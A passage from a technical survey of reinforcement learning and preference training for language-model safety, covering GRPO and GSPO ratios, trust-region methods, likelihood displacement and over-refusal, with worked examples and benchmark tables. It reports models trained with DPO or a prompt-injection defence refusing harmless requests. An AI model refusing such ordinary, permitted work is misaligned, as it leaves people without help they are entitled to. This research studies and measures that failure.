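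The safety results are less clear. When a separate reward model compared S2T-RLHF with ordinary PPO on AdvBench prompts, it preferred S2T-RLHF's response 52.5% of the time and PPO's 43.4%. On SafeRLHF prompts the split was 53.5% to 45.3%. Against SCAR, S2T-RLHF won on SafeRLHF prompts but lost on AdvBench, by 44.4% to 49.6%. These figures measure a reward model's preferences, not attack success rates. The method also made each training step 81.5% slower, mostly because it scores the edited responses.

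Assigning credit by sentence suits the refusal followed by compliance, because the response changes course at a sentence boundary. It is less suited to the cleaning instructions, because the steps of a dangerous procedure depend on each other. Chen and colleagues warn that this method may miss such dependencies in mathematical proofs and computer code. For such text, a judge could instead score the partial response at several points, and a drop in the score between two points would show which segment made the response dangerous. However, reward models trained on complete responses may be bad at scoring unfinished text.

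Another option is to combine the sequence and token levels, as GSPO-token does by using a separate advantage for each token and an importance ratio for the whole response. This could limit updates at the level of the response while still penalising "But" more than "I can't help with that". GSPO-token doesn't supply the token advantages, so the problem of finding the right tokens remains.

All the methods in this section train a model's weights. Using their token weights to train a steering vector could also change the vector's direction, but the vector would still act on every token.

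## Probability ratios and the stability of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often weights tokens by an importance ratio as well as by their advantages. Training multiplies each gradient by this ratio when it reuses responses from an older version of the policy. GRPO computes a ratio for each token, while GSPO computes one for the whole response.

### Why reused responses need a ratio

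Long responses take a long time to generate, and extra hardware doesn't make a single response finish sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch, split it into mini-batches and update the model once on each. All the responses come from the policy as it was before the first update, π_old, but the current policy π changes with each update.

Importance sampling corrects for the difference by using an identity:

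E_π[ r(x, y) ] = E_old[ ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) · r(x, y) ]

The left side averages over responses from the new policy, π, and the right side over responses from the old one, π_old. Suppose π_old refuses a harmful request 50% of the time and π refuses it 80% of the time, always in the same words. A refusal earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. The average reward over responses from π_old is then 0.5. If each refusal is weighted by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, the average becomes 0.8, the correct value for π.

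The identity holds only on average, and an estimate from a small batch can be far off. If the refusal rate rises from 1% to 50%, each refusal in the old batch gets a weight of 50. A batch of 16 responses has an 85% chance of containing no refusals, which gives an estimated new rate of 0. With one refusal, the estimate is 50 / 16 ≈ 3.1, while the true rate is 0.5.

PPO and GRPO avoid such large weights by computing a separate ratio for each token,

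wₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and by clipping it. For a response of n tokens with advantage A, GRPO maximises

(1/n) Σₜ min( wₜA, clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Clipping blocks an update only when the probability ratio is already outside the clipping range and the update would move it further out. A negative advantage lowers the ratio, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 30 is not clipped and still gets 30 times the usual weight.

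### GSPO's ratio for the whole response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to token ratios on the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". The reward applies to the whole response, so they think the correction and the clipping should too. They also argue that importance sampling requires an average over many samples, but a response contains only one token drawn from each next-token distribution. In their view, token ratios therefore add noise that builds up over long responses and can make training collapse.

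The argument about samples is not decisive, because a whole-response ratio also depends on a single draw, since two long responses in a batch are almost never identical. At both levels, any averaging has to happen across the batch.

GSPO's ratio is

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/n) = exp( (1/n) Σₜ log wₜ )

and its objective is min( sA, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), so it keeps or drops a response as a unit. The exponent 1/n puts responses of different lengths on a similar scale. Without it, as in SPO-VLM's ratio, changes to a few tokens can produce extreme values.

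Leaving out the clipping, the two methods move the weights in these directions:

- GRPO: A · (1/n) Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)
- GSPO: A · s · (1/n) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

GRPO weights each token by its own probability ratio, while GSPO gives every token in a response the same weight. Zheng and colleagues attribute GRPO's instability to its unequal weights.

Because of the nth root, however, s is no longer an importance ratio in the sense of the identity above. If the refusal in the first example has 20 tokens, GSPO weights it by 1.6^(1/20) = 1.024 instead of 1.6, and the estimated reward is 0.51 instead of 0.8. GSPO therefore corrects very little for the change of policy. It behaves much like REINFORCE with equal token weights, plus a filter that removes responses whose probability has changed too much.

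In GSPO-token, from the same paper, each token's own advantage Aₜ replaces A:

s · (1/n) Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If all the advantages in a response are equal, GSPO-token is equivalent to GSPO. If they differ, clipping can affect some tokens in the response and not others, because it depends on the sign of each Aₜ. For example, a response might refuse and then comply, with positive advantages on the refusal and negative ones on the rest. If the response as a whole has become too likely, GSPO-token stops reinforcing the refusal but continues to penalise the compliance.

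### The experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Zheng and colleagues compared GRPO and GSPO on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only a few of its sub-networks (experts) for each token. They made four updates from each batch. GRPO's ratio could range from 0.8 to 1.27 and GSPO's from 0.9997 to 1.0004. They say they tuned GRPO's limits carefully.

For the same amount of compute, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and did better on competition mathematics and programming. GRPO needed a technique called Routing Replay to train properly. After one update, about 10% of the experts the model activates for the same response change, so token ratios can jump even if the update was small. Routing Replay records the old policy's choice of experts and reuses it when computing the ratios. GSPO trained stably without it, which Zheng and colleagues say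 is because the probability of a whole response fluctuates much less than that of a single token.

GSPO clipped about a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO, and changing the clip ranges didn't remove this gap. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token gradients are noisy, since GSPO learned faster from fewer tokens. But GSPO's stricter clipping may have helped. Its range is almost 700 times narrower, so it drops responses soon after the policy moves and trains mostly on those that still fit the current policy. The experiment changes both the level of clipping, from token to sequence, and its strictness, so it can't show which made training stable.

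### Token ratios as a first-order approximation

Five months later, the same team gave a justification for token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, start from the identity for importance sampling and write each token's ratio as wₜ = 1 + δₜ. The ratio of the whole response is then

π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) … (1 + δₙ) = 1 + Σₜ δₜ + products such as δ₁δ₂

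If the two policies are close, every δₜ is small and the products are smaller still. Dropping them leaves 1 + Σₜ δₜ. The gradient of δₜ is wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), so the gradient of the expected reward becomes approximately

E_old[ r(x, y) · Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The token-level objective is REINFORCE with a probability ratio on each token. It is a first-order approximation to the sequence-level objective and is accurate while the two policies in the ratio stay close, so a reward for the whole response doesn't require a ratio for the whole response.

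Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied shallow safety alignment, give the exact error in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For each token, they multiply the change in that token's probability by the change in the probability of everything after it. There is therefore no error unless the probabilities of at least two tokens change.

The table compares four cases, using the clip ranges from the Qwen3 experiment and a positive advantage.

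| Change since the response was generated | True ratio | First-order estimate | GSPO's ratio | GRPO clips | GSPO clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, each 1% likelier | 7.3 | 3.0 | 1.01 | nothing | the whole response |
| 20 tokens, each 1% likelier | 1.22 | 1.20 | 1.01 | nothing | the whole response |
| 200 tokens, one rises from 0.02 to 0.6 | 30 | 30 | 1.017 | that token | the whole response |
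| The same, with the other 199 each 1.7% less likely | 0.99 | 26.6 | 0.99995 | that token | nothing |

In the first two rows, the same small change per token gives a poor approximation for a long answer and a good one for a short refusal. In the third row, the approximation is exact because only one token changed. GRPO drops that token and trains on the other 199, whereas GSPO drops all 200. In the last row, one token has become 30 times as likely, but many small falls in the probabilities of other tokens nearly offset this rise. The average therefore barely moves, and GSPO trains on every token.

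If the advantage were negative, neither method would clip anything in these four cases. In the third row, GRPO would then multiply one token's gradient by 30, while GSPO would multiply every token's gradient by 1.017. This is the clearest case for GSPO, because a single extreme ratio can't dominate its update.

The approximation also requires token probabilities to match between generation and training. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding differences give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. A token's ratio therefore combines this numerical mismatch with the real change in the policy. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding differences can also cause the two programs to select different experts.

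Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on the same Qwen3 model with 4,096 mathematics problems, responses of up to 32,768 tokens and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They generated responses at lower numerical precision than they used for training, which makes the mismatch deliberately large. With one update per batch, they found:

- Token-level REINFORCE with a ratio correcting for the mismatch was the most stable version and scored highest.
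- Dividing each response's contribution by its length kept training stable but lowered the scores.
- Leaving out the correction for the mismatch made training collapse quickly.

With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early unless it used both clipping and Routing Replay. With eight updates, training remained stable only with the version of Routing Replay that copies the experts chosen by the generating software. Stable runs reached similar peak scores regardless of the number of updates per batch.

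The result on length counts against GRPO and GSPO equally, because both divide by n. This division gives more weight to each token of a short response, so the gradient no longer approximates the gradient of the expected reward. But the experiment tests only this division, not GSPO's ratio or its whole-response clipping, which Zheng and colleagues left for future work. It shows that token-level training can be stable on a large mixture-of-experts model, but not that such training beats GSPO.

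### Trust Region Masking

The length of the response affects how close the two policies have to be. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy, so that improving the approximate objective also improves the true one. This works if the expected gain is larger than the approximation's worst possible error.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why the usual guarantee fails for long responses. A change at one token alters the text that every later token follows. The possible error at position t is therefore the size of the change there multiplied by how far the preceding text has drifted, and the drift can grow with every token. Adding up over the response gives the classical bound

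error ≤ n(n − 1) · D

where D is the largest divergence KL(π_old ‖ π) at any token. With D = 0.0001, the bound is 0.038 for 20 tokens, 4.0 for 200 and 1,677 for 4,096. Rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so only the first of these figures is any use.

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that grow more slowly with length. For 4,096 tokens, the best bound lowers the figure from 1,677 to 8.2, or to 4.1 with a further assumption about the divergence. They call this guarantee non-vacuous, but 4.1 is still four times the highest possible reward.

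The paper gives two reasons why PPO's clipping can't enforce the limit. First, the clipping is one-sided. Suppose the generating software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9 because the model has switched experts. The ratio is 900, and if the advantage is negative, the rule doesn't clip the update. (The paper prints these two probabilities the other way round, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.) Second, even removing every such token from the loss doesn't reduce D, which measures the difference between the two policies, because it doesn't bring them closer. The later tokens also still follow text that the current policy might hardly ever write.

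Trust Region Masking drops an entire response if the divergence at any token exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the average divergence, and developers can combine the two tests. Dropped responses count as zeros in the batch average, so the remaining ones don't gain weight.

But Li and colleagues acknowledge that dropping responses doesn't restore the guarantee either. The bound requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context that the old policy can reach. Responses are dropped only when this condition fails, and then the bound doesn't apply. Masking still protects against the noisiest updates, and a high rejection rate is a warning sign that the policies have drifted apart. Li and colleagues recommend keeping at least 70% of responses.

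The maximum test also rejects long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could fail it. If each token has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the method drops 2% of 20-token responses, 18% of 200-token responses and 98% of 4,096-token responses. Li and colleagues propose versions that adjust for length.

In the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, both the maximum test and the average test kept mathematics training stable. Training was less stable with PPO's clipping than with unclipped token ratios. Two looser thresholds failed when used separately but worked when combined. The successful threshold for the maximum test was 0.05, 500 times the divergence in the worked bound, so the guarantee explains little of its success. The result is practical evidence for filtering whole responses.

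### Better token limits and mixed ratios

Qi and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), still sets limits at the token level, but it limits how much probability moves instead of the ratio of new to old probability that PPO limits. That ratio depends heavily on how likely the token was to begin with. If a rare token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a likely token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, within the usual range, although 19% of the probability has moved. The simplest version of DPPO uses the absolute difference between the token's old and new probabilities.

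They also looked for the updates that cause collapse. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems, they started from an unstable method without clipping and blocked only updates on tokens that were in low-scoring responses and had already fallen in probability by at least 0.5. This stabilised training, although such updates never made up more than about 0.5% of the total. The finding supports Zheng and colleagues' view that a few tokens can ruin training, but the remedy didn't require a whole-response ratio.

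*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the limit depend on the token's position as well. An early change affects more of the response, so the paper's method, CPPO, starts with DPPO's limit and relaxes it by up to 25% towards the end. It also keeps a running total of the divergence and tightens the limit when the preceding text has drifted too far. The table gives average scores on three years of the AIME mathematics competition, with one column for each Qwen3 model, using each method's best result within the same number of training steps.

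| Method | Where the limit applies | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | token ratio | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| DPPO | token divergence | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Trust Region Masking, maximum | whole response | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | whole response | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| CPPO | token divergence, by position and running total | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

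Of the two whole-response methods, the maximum test scored 20.3 on the largest model and the average test scored 49.0, about as well as DPPO, a token-level method. In these runs, how a method measured drift and how strict it was mattered more than whether it dropped tokens or whole responses. CPPO's lead over DPPO is easier to interpret because the two use the same divergence measure and base threshold. CPPO did worse when Mao and colleagues shuffled its limits across positions, which shows that the order of the limits matters.

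Others combine the levels. Min, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, replace the ratio with a mixture,

m = a · wₜ + (1 − a) · s

and clip each part separately before mixing. In one version a is always 0.5. In the other, a is larger where the model is less certain about the next token. Their study is also one of the better comparisons of GRPO and GSPO, because all methods shared the same data and training settings apart from the clip ranges. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests.

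| Method | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| GSPO | 39.3 | 53.6 | 55.4 |
| Equal mixture | 42.6 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Mixture by uncertainty | 44.3 | 54.3 | 59.7 |

GSPO and GRPO are within 0.6 points of each other on every model, a much smaller difference than GSPO's original curves suggest. Both mixtures do better, but the reason is unclear. Min and colleagues clip the whole-response ratio at 0.8 and 1.28, which an average over many tokens will seldom reach. That ratio stays close to 1, so an equal mixture mainly halves each token ratio's distance from 1, turning 1.2 into about 1.1. The mixtures also allow larger increases than their GRPO baseline, which clips at 1.2. Token weights closer to 1 and a higher upper limit might produce the same gain without any whole-response ratio.

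In *HISPO*, Lai-Dang and Shin (2026) compute one probability ratio for each segment of a response, placing the boundaries where the model is most uncertain. They trained small additions to Qwen3-1.7B-Base rather than all its weights, and most responses from the baseline methods had 600 to 1,000 tokens. GSPO had higher average accuracy than GRPO on three of six mathematics tests, lower on two and the same on one. HISPO matched or exceeded the best baseline on five of the six. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 3.75 points above GRPO and 2.5 above GSPO. The model trained with HISPO also wrote longer responses, so the segments may not be the cause of its higher scores.

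Another approach reduces the influence of extreme tokens gradually instead of clipping them. Glazyrina, Kryzhanovskiy and Ischenko (2026), in *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization*, do this within an average over the whole response. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their best version solved 91.6% of school mathematics problems, compared with 84.5% for GRPO. That experiment didn't include GSPO. The paper reports much higher scores for GSPO than for GRPO on larger models, but describes that part as "a calibrated transfer study rather than completed training on all settings", so those scores are weak evidence.

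### What carries over to safety training

Safety experiments that train the same model with both GRPO and GSPO are hard to find. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) used GSPO, which it called stable and efficient, for safety training of Qwen3-4B. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trained a vision-language model to reason about safety, and its ablation varied the rewards. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) compared GRPO with DPO, supervised methods and several GRPO variants, but it doesn't list GSPO as a baseline.

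Neither kind of ratio helps when every response in a group earns the same reward. GRPO and GSPO score each response against its group, so if all eight responses are refusals with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If seven refusals score 1 and one harmful answer scores 0, each refusal gets an advantage of +0.38 and the harmful answer gets −2.65. The Qwen3Guard team dealt with this problem by removing groups that were entirely safe or entirely unsafe. *CHASE* (2026), which trains models against rewritten attack prompts, found that most of its groups were nearly uniform. GRPO produced only occasional refusals of the harder prompts, and a second stage of supervised fine-tuning on the best refusals made them reliable.

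The choice of ratio also makes no difference when a developer takes only one update per batch. The current policy is then the one that generated the responses, so every wₜ and s equals 1, apart from numerical mismatch, and the GRPO and GSPO gradients above are identical. Refusals are short and quick to generate, so developers have less reason to reuse them in safety training. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors with plain REINFORCE, which needed no ratio.

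If a developer reuses responses, most arguments against token ratios are weaker for refusals. The first-order estimate for the 20-token refusal was 1.20, compared with a true ratio of 1.22, and even the classical error bound was small at that length. Models without experts also avoid the routing changes that caused the most problems for GRPO.

GSPO, however, would need new clip limits for short refusals. A response of n tokens reaches the upper limit of 1.0004 when its true probability ratio reaches 1.0004ⁿ, which is about 5 for 4,000 tokens, 1.083 for 200 and only 1.008 for 20. If the probability of one token in a 20-token refusal rises from 0.500 to just over 0.504 and nothing else changes, GSPO no longer reinforces any of the refusal. Limits tuned on long mathematical solutions could therefore make a model learn short refusals very slowly.

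Qi and colleagues' work on token limits may be more relevant. A safety-trained model is often almost certain of the first word of a refusal, and PPO's usual limits would let a single batch lower that word's probability from 0.99 to 0.80. Their finding about harmful updates also matters, because a model that readily complies gives high probability to the words of its harmful answers, so safety training has to penalise likely tokens. That kind of update caused collapse in their experiment. CPPO's stricter limits on early tokens could protect a refusal the model already gives, but they might also slow training that needs to change the opening words.

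The closest test to preference training also comes from Qi and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue data and Gemma-2-9B-It on a general preference dataset, using a learned reward model for both. DPPO raised the reward faster than GRPO and reached a higher final value each time. Both methods set limits at the token level, so the results support DPPO's limits over GRPO's. They don't settle whether those limits make a model safer, because reward does not measure attack success or over-refusal.

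One update to a steering vector shifts the activations at every position, so many token probabilities can change slightly at once. In the table of worked examples, the first-order estimate for this case was good for 20 tokens and poor for 200. A developer who wants to reuse responses could measure the estimate's error directly by computing the true ratio, which takes one pass of the steered model over each stored response. The mathematics results are most likely to apply to safety training for reasoning models, whose responses can run to thousands of tokens before any refusal appears.

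## Falling refusal probability and over-refusal in preference training

DPO uses no importance ratios, so it avoids the instabilities that come from reusing responses, but it has two other problems that matter for safety. Training a model to prefer one refusal over another can make it refuse less often, and training it to prefer refusals over harmful answers can make it refuse harmless requests too.

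### How the margin can grow while refusals become rarer

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. This margin grows when the preferred response becomes more likely, but also when both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls faster. Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training even though the margin grows. Since probabilities sum to one, when both responses become less likely, the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

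Suppose a model can respond to a harmful request in three ways, and the training pair ranks a polite refusal above a blunt one. The table shows two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Harmless result | Displaced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
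| Margin | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

The loss is the same in the last two columns, yet in one of them the model complies 65% of the time.

Training can produce the displaced result because the responses depend on shared activations. If each response had its own independent score, training would raise the score of the polite refusal, lower that of the blunt one and leave compliance alone. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with that token's vector. When each response is a single token, a DPO step moves the activation along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

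The first coordinate represents refusal and the second politeness. The polite refusal is (1, 1), the blunt refusal is (2, 0) and polite compliance is (−2, 1). Subtracting the rejected vector, the blunt refusal, from the preferred one, the polite refusal, gives (−1, 1), which points towards politeness but away from refusal. Moving the activation by 0.8 times this difference changes the three responses' scores by 0, −1.6 and +2.4 respectively, which gives the displaced column. Early in training, the probability of the polite refusal rises slightly, to 0.53, before compliance becomes more likely.

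### Training on pairs of refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proposed this explanation in *Unintentional Unalignment* and first demonstrated the effect on one-word answers. They taught three models to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token, then trained each with DPO on one prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. The displacement was harmless in other cases, such as when "Yes" lost probability to "yes".

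For longer responses, the theory adds a dependence on the activations from which the model predicts each token. Let H⁺ be the sum of these activations over the preferred response and H⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

If H⁺ = (3, 1) and H⁻ = (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If H⁻ is (−1, 3) instead, the score is 0 − 10 = −10. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement. The derivation treats activations as if training could change them directly, and it sets a group of coefficients, which are mostly positive in practice, to one.

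Despite these simplifications, the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last activations, showed no such relationship.

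The safety experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals were preferred over non-refusals. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

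DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drop was similar on held-out prompts. The experiment didn't reward helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and usefulness doesn't explain the drop. The choice of reward model doesn't explain it either, since breaking ties at random gave similar results.

Razin and colleagues then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. They adjusted the scores because a long rejected response raises the unadjusted score, and harmful answers are often longer than refusals. Filtering prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well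 as keeping 5%, but the refusal rate fell when more were kept.

The filter mostly removes pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. Training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates, so the problem isn't specific to pairs of refusals. A developer with a good refusal classifier might get much of the filter's benefit by dropping both kinds, without computing CHES scores. Xu and colleagues' earlier results suggest the same, because their DPO model became much safer after they removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

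### Later work on displacement

Displacement doesn't always make a model less safe. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2 on PKU-SafeRLHF, the probability of preferred responses fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO. Yet attack success on AdvBench also fell, from 46.4% to 8.5% with DPO and to 1.4% with SafeDPO. Because their pairs mostly contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones, the lost probability may have shifted to other refusals. That would also fit the rise in over-refusal they found, but they didn't trace where the probability went.

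Reinforcement learning on new responses can also cause a version of this problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO often raises the probability of correct answers only slightly, or lowers it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools, where the effect is worse when wrong responses resemble correct ones or when the model already gives the wrong ones a low probability.

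*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also focuses on low probability. It reduces the gradient that lowers the probability of a rejected response once that response has become very unlikely. Ordinary DPO scales its updates only by the margin, so it can keep pushing down a response that the model would almost never write.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that filtering discards useful information. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines the yes-or-no results into an update. When both responses are refusals, a change that makes both less likely fails this check, even though it could increase DPO's margin. The tests on pairs were consistent with less displacement, but the main evaluations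 measured general response quality, not refusal.

### Refusal words that rise on every prompt

Over-refusal has a different cause. If the training pairs for harmful prompts favour refusals and nothing penalises refusing harmless prompts, a model can satisfy the loss by refusing more often in general. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, by Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), gives unusually direct evidence of this.

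Tran and colleagues began with models that looked safe overall but handled requests for adult content badly. They trained a replica of Alpaca-7B with DPO, first on helpfulness preferences and then on safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reducing the penalty for leaving the reference policy fixed the problem with adult content but often made the model less helpful.

To see why, they fed the models prompts made of 10 to 40 random tokens and compared the next-token scores before and after safety training. Words that open unhelpful replies, such as "None", had gained much more than other tokens. The prompts contained no request, so the shift didn't depend on what the user asked. The shift was larger when the penalty was weaker, and it varied with the position in the response.

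Apologising for not understanding gibberish is reasonable, so this result alone doesn't prove over-refusal. But Tran and colleagues also found that correcting the shift made the models answer more ordinary requests. Their method, Token-level Safety-Debiased Inference (TSDI), averages the change in each token's score over 500 random prompts, separately for each of the first 20 positions, and subtracts that average during generation. It requires no further training.

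Suppose "Sorry" competes with one other opening word and starts 4 points behind it on both a harmless and a harmful prompt, which gives it a probability of 1.8%. Safety training adds 3 points on the harmless prompt and 9 on the harmful one, raising the probabilities to 27% and 99%. If the average shift on random prompts is 3 points, TSDI returns the probability on the harmless prompt to 1.8% but also lowers it on the harmful prompt to 88%, so the correction risks weakening justified refusals.

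In the experiments, safety stayed high while the model's helpfulness win rate against its supervised starting point rose from 0.59 to 0.67. The share of harmless requests answered without a stock refusal phrase improved more clearly. Some responses lost their opening apology but were still unhelpful, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of correcting tokens.

Filtering the training data had limited benefit. Removing nearly 2,000 training examples that began with refusal words left the shift largely unchanged. Removing the 577 pairs in which a classifier rated the preferred response clearly less safe than the rejected one made the model safer at the same settings. However, models trained with and without those pairs had about the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

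Adding well-chosen harmless examples looks more promising than removing refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to harmless parts of harmful training prompts. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" can sound dangerous but are routine in database work. The method extracts such parts and builds harmless training requests around them. On Llama 2, training with these requests led to much less over-refusal than training with Alpaca's general instructions, and it still improved safety.

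*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) addresses over-refusal by including preference pairs for harmless prompts, in which the helpful answer is preferred and an unnecessary refusal is rejected. These pairs give DPO examples where refusing is wrong, which pairs from harmful prompts alone can't provide.

Harmless prompts don't help if the preference pairs teach the wrong distinction. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examines a defence that uses DPO on 30,000 pairs to train AI agents to ignore malicious instructions hidden in ordinary tasks. The model learned to react to combinations of security terms and trigger words, so it refused material containing phrases such as "disable authentication for internal APIs", even in harmless technical documentation.

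### Suan limits each response separately

Suan, which Cherednichenko and Klypa introduced in September 2026, targets over-refusal and loss of quality through the loss itself. They designed its gradient first and then worked out the corresponding loss. The first of its two terms compares complete responses:

L_P = −log σ( log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) + τ )

Unlike DPO's margin, this comparison doesn't involve the reference policy. The constant τ makes the weight on a pair shrink sooner. With τ = 1, the value used in the main experiments, the weight is 0.27 when the two responses are equally likely and 0.018 when the preferred response's log-probability is higher by 3.

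The second term holds both responses near the reference policy. Writing ℓ⁺ and ℓ⁻ for their log-ratios, it is

L_R = log cosh( ℓ⁺ / 2 ) + log cosh( ℓ⁻ / 2 )

The function log cosh is zero at zero and rises in both directions. Its gradient pulls each response back towards its reference probability with a strength of at most ½, however far that response's probability has moved. The total loss is L_P + βL_R, so at β = 0.1 the pull is at most 0.05.

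In the example with two refusals, L_P is the same for the harmless and the displaced results, but L_R is 0.18 for the harmless result and 0.51 for the displaced one. Suan's total loss therefore differs between the two results, while DPO's loss is the same for both. Compliance can't gain much probability if the two refusals stay near their original values, even though the formula doesn't include compliance.

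The first term works poorly when responses differ greatly in length. If a refusal has 20 tokens and a harmful answer has 300, and each token has an average log-probability of −1, their total log-probabilities differ by 280. The weight is then practically zero, as if the model had already learned to refuse. But the model may still comply almost every time, because there are countless ways to write a long harmful answer and each one is improbable. With Suan as printed, the model would learn almost nothing from such a pair.

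Cherednichenko and Klypa also included Suan in the comparison of DPO, IPO and SafeDPO mentioned earlier. Each model first received supervised training on Alpaca's instructions. The table averages their results over the eight models. Quality is a judge's rating from 1 to 5 on AlpacaEval, and every other column is a percentage.

| Method | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HarmBench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Quality | MMLU accuracy |
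|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 42.6 | 39.6 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 4.31 | 59.0 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 4.8 | 25.3 | 31.7 | 3.93 | 54.6 |
| IPO | 22.6 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 4.30 | 58.3 |
| SafeDPO | 1.7 | 5.1 | 17.7 | 20.6 | 3.15 | 49.9 |
| Suan | 11.2 | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.0 | 4.37 | 57.7 |

DPO cut attack success by almost 90% but led to refusals of about a quarter of the harmless prompts in XSTest and nearly a third of those in OR-Bench. Suan kept over-refusal about as low as IPO did and blocked many more attacks than IPO. However, about twice as many attacks succeeded with Suan as with DPO, so the claim that Suan closes the gap with DPO on harmlessness is overstated. SafeDPO's low attack success is hard to interpret, because several of its models gave very poor answers to ordinary requests.

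The comparison also favours Suan somewhat. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ on three of the tests they later used for evaluation, whereas the other methods used published default settings. Varying τ from 0.5 to 3 made little difference, so the tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result. A fairer test would tune every method to the same attack success rate and then compare over-refusal.

### B-DPO changes the balance between the two responses

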